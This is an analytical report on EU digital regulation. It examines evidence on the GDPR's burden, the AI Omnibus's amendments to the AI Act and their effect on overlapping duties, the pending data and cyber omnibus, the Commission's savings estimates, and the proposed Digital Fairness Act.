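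The 2% figure relies on a general index of how countries regulate product markets. That index is a poor guide to the burden of the GDPR or the AI Act, and it doesn't measure overlap between rules, so the figure does not show that digital law is harmless.

Tomić and Dragičević also compared patent applications before and after three EU laws or programmes. European patents in core AI technologies grew by 98%, compared with 79% for American ones. However, their "after" period for the AI Act is only 2021, when the Commission had only just proposed it. For the GDPR, they counted patents in computer security and encryption. A privacy law may well increase demand for such inventions while making business harder for companies that sell advertising or train chatbots.

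Their results do count against the strongest version of the complaint, because European research spending continued to grow after the GDPR. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), a Spanish analysis of the plan to postpone parts of the AI Act, reaches the compatible conclusion that a delay would not give Europe the scale, capital or technological autonomy it lacks.

Many AI companies have also entered or stayed in the EU despite the rules. The Code's signatories range from Google and Microsoft to small developers such as Pleias. The EU market is evidently valuable enough for the largest companies to accept several regulators. Their presence is much weaker evidence about small firms, because a list of signatories cannot include companies that decided not to enter the EU.

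### A study that could isolate duplication

To test whether duplicated rules deter firms, a study would need a case where the amount of repeated work changed but the duties stayed the same. None of the research on the GDPR had such a case, because the law changed the duties and their enforcement at the same time.

The cheapest first step would be to improve survey questions. Researchers could ask how many hours a company's staff spent in the past year giving an authority information that another authority already had, rather than asking whether regulation is an obstacle. They could then ask whether the company had delayed or cancelled a product in the EU, and whether it would have launched the product if it could have submitted that information only once. The sample should include companies outside the EU that considered entering, since a survey of existing European firms would miss those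 that the rules deterred from entering. Respondents may exaggerate, so researchers should check some answers against time sheets and the submitted documents.

A randomized trial would give stronger evidence. A group of authorities could ask companies to volunteer, then randomly choose half of them to submit one shared document with a short supplement for each authority, while the others continued to write separate reports. Both groups would have the same duties, so any difference in working hours or launch dates would be an effect of the duplication. The authorities should also check whether the shared document left out anything important, because that would mean some of the apparently repeated work had a purpose.

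The trial would need more participants than the Code can provide. If the true saving were 20 hours per company and the hours typically varied by 40 between companies, researchers would need about 63 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The total, about 126, is six times the number of companies that have signed the whole Code. Banks, medical device makers or companies that report cyber incidents would be more suitable participants, but the results would have to be applied to model developers with caution.

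Machinery offers a larger natural experiment. From August 2028, machine builders should have one law to follow for their AI, while medical device makers would have two unless legislators change device law first. The level of protection is supposed to be consistent, so the main difference would be the number of laws. Researchers could compare changes in compliance hours, certification times, and the numbers of new products and small firms entering each sector, but they would have to allow for other differences, such as a shortage of certification bodies for medical devices. They would need to start collecting data in 2027, because nobody can reliably reconstruct working hours once the rules have changed.

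## The Digital Omnibus: removing overlaps by changing the law

The Digital Omnibus, a package that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, will give machine builders a single law for their AI. In Brussels, an "omnibus" is a bill that amends many laws at once. The Commission presented this one as simplification, but only a small part of what has become law so far removes duplicated work, and that part does almost nothing for model providers.

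### Two bills at different speeds

*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) traces the package to the Draghi report and the Commission's 2025 work programme, which aimed to cut reporting burdens by at least 25%. According to *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026), the package is one of around a dozen omnibus bills since February 2025, on subjects including defence, chemicals and agriculture.

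The digital package consists of two bills. One, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), became the AI Omnibus. The other, the data and cyber omnibus, covers data protection, cookies, data sharing and incident reporting, and is still under negotiation.

Legislators' deadline for the AI Omnibus was 2 August 2026, when many of the rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its amendments on 26 March and replaced them on 16 June with a text it had agreed with the Council. It passed that text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

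The data and cyber omnibus is moving more slowly. The Council of the EU agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council wants to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had proposed to narrow.

Parliament has no position yet. noyb's *Ranking* covers more than 1,000 amendments to the data protection and privacy provisions alone. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described Parliament's camps as still far apart. Parliament has since paused its talks because of disagreements within its largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December article by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv. McGrath had hoped to see a position in the first quarter of 2027, which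 now looks optimistic.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

The table sorts the main changes by their effect.

| Effect | Main changes |
|---|---|
| Less overlap with other laws | Machinery moves to its own law; the Commission may limit requirements that product law already covers; joint standards and guidelines; firms can reuse parts of a data protection assessment; certification bodies can submit a single application |
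| Postponed duties | High-risk rules; marking of AI-generated content by existing systems; national test programmes |
| New duties | Bans on systems that produce sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material; agreements between makers of high-risk systems and their model suppliers |
| Lighter duties | AI training for staff; documentation for mid-sized firms; registration of some systems; a narrower definition of safety components |
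| Different supervision | The AI Office alone supervises some AI systems |

The European Parliament and Council made 43 numbered amendments to the AI Act. Ten of them, by a generous count, deal mainly with overlap between the Act and other laws, and one of those ten only repeats an existing cybersecurity rule. The count is a crude measure because the machinery amendment affects a whole industry, while others matter mostly to certification bodies.

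The Commission's bill would have left the Machinery Regulation alone. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces the change to the Council's position of March 2026 and to Parliament, which wanted the same treatment for all the product laws. The largest removal of overlap in the AI Omnibus therefore came from the Council and Parliament.

Some of the smaller changes are well designed. Software that decides which emergency patients a doctor should see first may be high-risk both as a medical device and as a use that the AI Act lists separately. Its maker now needs to follow only the certification procedure in device law. An equality body that suspects that a hiring tool discriminates can get the tool's AI Act documents from the authority that supervises the tool. If that authority already has the documents, the company doesn't have to send them again, although the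 equality body can still use any power it has under other laws to question the company directly.

#### Postponed duties

The delays are the most important change in practice.

| Duty | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
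| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| A regulatory sandbox (supervised test programme) in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |

The high-risk rules were not ready to apply, because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up their authorities. The Commission wanted the rules to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan for these more easily, but if the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or hope for another postponement.

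A delay does not remove any duplication. A bank that would have needed two impact assessments for its credit-scoring tool in August 2026 will still need both in December 2027.

#### New and lighter duties

The Council and Parliament both added the bans on sexual images to the Commission's bill in March 2026, two months after the Commission opened its investigation of X over Grok.

Parliament also kept the duty on AI literacy, which the Commission wanted to abolish. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. They must now take measures to help staff gain this knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level.

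Small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees, gained several privileges that smaller firms already had. They can use a simplified documentation form, which certification bodies must accept. For many breaches, their maximum fine is now the lower of a fixed amount and a share of turnover. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would risk a fine of up to €3 million for breaking the high-risk rules, down from €15 million.

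### What changed for model providers

The AI Omnibus did not amend Article 53 or 55, so model providers' duties under them are unchanged. No amendment lets a provider meet these duties with work done under another law. The lower maximum fines for small mid-caps don't apply to breaches of these duties.

Within Chapter V, legislators changed only Article 56(6). The Commission could previously approve a code of practice through an implementing act, which would have given the code general validity throughout the EU. It no longer has that power, but it must publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. The legislators reasoned that codes have too little legal effect to need formal approval. The change makes little difference to signatories, who can still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate.

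Outside Chapter V, the AI Omnibus adds work for model providers, because they will need written agreements with the makers of high-risk systems that use their models. It also lets providers use sensitive data to look for bias, under strict conditions.

One change may simplify incident reporting for a few providers. A provider that builds a high-risk system on its own model will normally report serious incidents with that system to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. If an incident involved both the model and the system, the provider would deal with the same office about both, although the two reporting duties remain separate.

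### How much of the data and cyber omnibus concerns duplication

The second bill deals more with duplicated compliance work. The table sorts nine of the Commission's main proposals, any of which legislators may still change or drop.

| Proposal | Would it reduce repeated work? |
|---|---|
| A single entry point for incident reports | Yes, if companies can enter shared facts once |
| Repeal of most of the 2019 regulation on platforms and their business users | Yes, where the Digital Services Act covers the same duties |
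| Cookie consent under the GDPR whenever personal data are involved | Yes, because one law would replace two |
| A common template for data protection impact assessments | Yes, for companies active in several countries |
| A merger of three data laws into the Data Act | Partly, because companies would have fewer laws to read but many of the same duties |
| Fewer notifications of data breaches | Mostly no, because it would end some reports altogether |
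| Easier use of personal data for AI training | No |
| Refusal of abusive requests for personal data | No |
| A duty for websites to follow privacy signals from browsers | No, it would add a duty |

About half of these proposals would reduce repeated work, compared with roughly a quarter of the amendments in the AI Omnibus. None of them covers the reports and documents that model providers prepare under the AI Act, but providers would benefit from the changes to their other duties.

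A repeal that removes real duplication can also remove protections that the remaining law lacks. The 2019 regulation normally requires a booking site to give hotels at least 15 days' notice before changing its terms. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users about significant changes but sets no notice period. If legislators repeal the older rule without replacing it, hotels may have less time to find another site.

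### The savings estimate

The Commission estimated that the package would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It expects a companion proposal for European Business Wallets to save them €150 billion a year. Companies would use these digital tools to identify themselves and exchange verified documents with authorities. The wallets could reduce repeated submissions, but only if authorities accepted the same documents.

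The Commission usually estimates administrative costs with the standard cost model. Officials multiply the number of companies by how often each performs a task, how many hours it takes and what an hour of work costs. If a reform saved 10,000 companies ten hours a year at €50 an hour, the estimated saving would be €5 million a year. A thousand reforms of that size would be needed to save €5 billion in one year.

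The model counts every saved hour the same, whether a company has stopped copying facts into a second form or stopped reporting a data breach to the authorities. The €5 billion total therefore does not show how much would come from ending duplication. That share could be small, since several of the time-saving changes, such as simpler documents for mid-sized firms, do not address overlap between laws.

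The result also depends heavily on assumptions about how many companies a rule affects and how long they spend complying with it. An impact assessment would normally set out these assumptions and compare alternatives. The Commission published a staff working document with the AI bill, but *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that the Commission carried out no comprehensive impact assessment for the package.

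Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR costs companies €18.1 billion a year. If companies saved the whole €5 billion over three years, their annual savings would be less than a tenth of that cost. The comparison is rough because they estimated the higher cost of using data rather than the cost of paperwork.

### The dispute over deregulation

Many companies that asked for simplification are disappointed with the result. According to Stan, Politico interviewed 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies about all the omnibus bills, and they complained that the process was too slow, costly and complicated. Martynas Barysas of BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, said the effort was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks. Business groups from the Nordic countries have proposed seven amendments to make the data and cyber omnibus go further, according to Svenskt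 Näringsliv.

Industry is right that the AI Omnibus removes little duplication. The complaint about speed is less convincing for that law, which took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, than for the data and cyber omnibus. However, some critics, such as Raposo, want lighter requirements rather than fewer repeated ones.

Other critics think the package lowers protection. A study for Parliament's internal market committee, published on 24 February 2026, found that the Commission's changes tended to weaken European standards on data protection and AI supervision, according to Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of “deregulation”*.

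That study assessed the Commission's original bills, and legislators have since changed several of the disputed points. They kept a weaker version of the literacy duty, allowed the use of sensitive data to counter bias only where it is "strictly necessary", and added the bans. The Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data, which would remove one of the main objections to the other bill.

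The final AI Omnibus still lowers protection in some respects, mostly by delaying requirements. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects someone in the summer of 2027, that person would have to rely on equality and data protection law, because the tool's maker will not yet have had to meet the Act's requirements on data and human oversight. Some reductions are permanent, such as the weaker AI literacy duty. Companies that decide a system in a listed category is not high-risk also no longer have to explain why in the EU's database, though they must still document their reasons and show them to authorities on request.

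Rights groups have a stronger case against the data and cyber omnibus. noyb's *KI* accuses the Irish presidency of the Council of writing a paper, since leaked, that puts AI companies' profits before fundamental rights, and calls the plan "digital expropriation". That is campaign language, but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) also concludes that the Council's final position often makes data easier to use at the expense of data protection. Allowing more AI training on personal data may be good policy, but it does not remove duplicated compliance work.

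The same is true of the proposal on abusive requests. Turki describes a European Trade Union Institute study that found the bill would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have used requests for their personal data to defend their rights at work, and answering those requests does not require the company to duplicate a report.

The Commission answers, in McGrath's words, that simplification "does not mean deregulation". This is true of the changes that remove overlap. For example, the Commission may limit an AI Act requirement for a product only if another law protects people at least as well. Postponing or lightening duties, however, is deregulation. Missing standards were a good reason to delay the high-risk rules, but people will have less protection until those rules apply.

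In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, technology policy expert Berjon similarly finds that a few of the data provisions achieve real simplification, but that more of them would work against the Commission's stated aims.

Combining the two kinds of change in one bill also delays a reform that would help companies. Almost nobody objects in principle to reporting a cyberattack once instead of three times, but it has to wait while Parliament argues about AI training and cookies. Legislators could have dealt with it sooner in a separate bill.

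### The digital fitness check

On the day it proposed the package, the Commission also began consulting on a digital fitness check, which evaluates the EU's digital laws together. Under the Commission's guidelines, a fitness check examines whether a group of related laws is effective, efficient, relevant, consistent with one another and better made at EU level than nationally. The digital check also covers the laws' combined effect on competitiveness, which evaluations of single laws tend to miss.

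The consultation closed on 11 March 2026. The results are due in early 2027, and the Commission had not published any by early December 2026.

The check could provide the evidence that the omnibus lacked, depending on what the Commission asks. Consultations attract organisations with the time and motive to answer, and a company that finds a law burdensome may not know how much of the work another law also requires. The Commission would learn more by comparing the laws duty by duty and surveying how many hours companies spend on each duty. It should also ask what authorities do with the reports they receive, because a report that nobody reads may be a better candidate for removal than two similar reports that serve different purposes.

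A fitness check does not change any law. If the Commission proposed amendments in mid-2027 and they moved as quickly as the AI Omnibus, they would enter into force in early 2028. Changes as controversial as those in the data and cyber omnibus would take longer.

### The Digital Fairness Act

While the Commission tries to remove overlaps, it is also proposing laws that could create new ones. The Digital Fairness Act, which it proposed on 11 November 2026, is a consumer protection law that would cover manipulative and addictive design, personalised advertising, and AI chatbots and agents. The week before, the Commission's work programme for 2027 had emphasised enforcing existing laws.

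*Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) sets out the objections of CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies. CCIA Europe argues that the Digital Services Act, the Consumer Rights Directive and the GDPR already cover the practices that the Digital Fairness Act would regulate, and that the recently proposed EU KIDS Act also targets addictive design. Data protection, consumer and market surveillance authorities would have overlapping responsibilities. In cases led by the Commission, fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover, the same maximum as under the Digital Services Act.

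The largest services face overlapping requirements. Under the Digital Services Act, OpenAI will have to consider whether ChatGPT's search function harms people's mental well-being. New rules on chatbots and addictive design could require it to examine some of the same features again for a consumer authority.

The Digital Fairness Act might also cover the design of smaller services. Neither the Digital Services Act's yearly risk assessments nor the AI Act's model rules cover the design of a companion app with ten million European users, for example. The same provision could therefore duplicate work for OpenAI and give the app's users protection they do not have now. CCIA Europe acknowledges that a common EU law might also reduce differences between national rules.

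The association also warns that the bill could conflict with the GDPR. The bill would protect a wider group of vulnerable consumers, including people with addictions or in financial distress, and platforms would be expected to foresee such vulnerabilities. CCIA Europe fears that companies would have to monitor their users and collect sensitive data, although the GDPR requires them to collect as little as possible. But a gambling app, for example, can assume that some of its users are addicted and design its spending limits accordingly, without profiling anyone. The conflict would be serious only if authorities expected the app to identify those users individually.

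Parliament and the Council can still prevent most of the duplication before the bill becomes law. They could let a very large platform submit the relevant part of its Digital Services Act assessment, with a supplement covering any gaps, and put one authority in charge of each case. The companion app would still have to meet the new duties in full. Adding these provisions now would be much easier than removing the overlap later through another omnibus.
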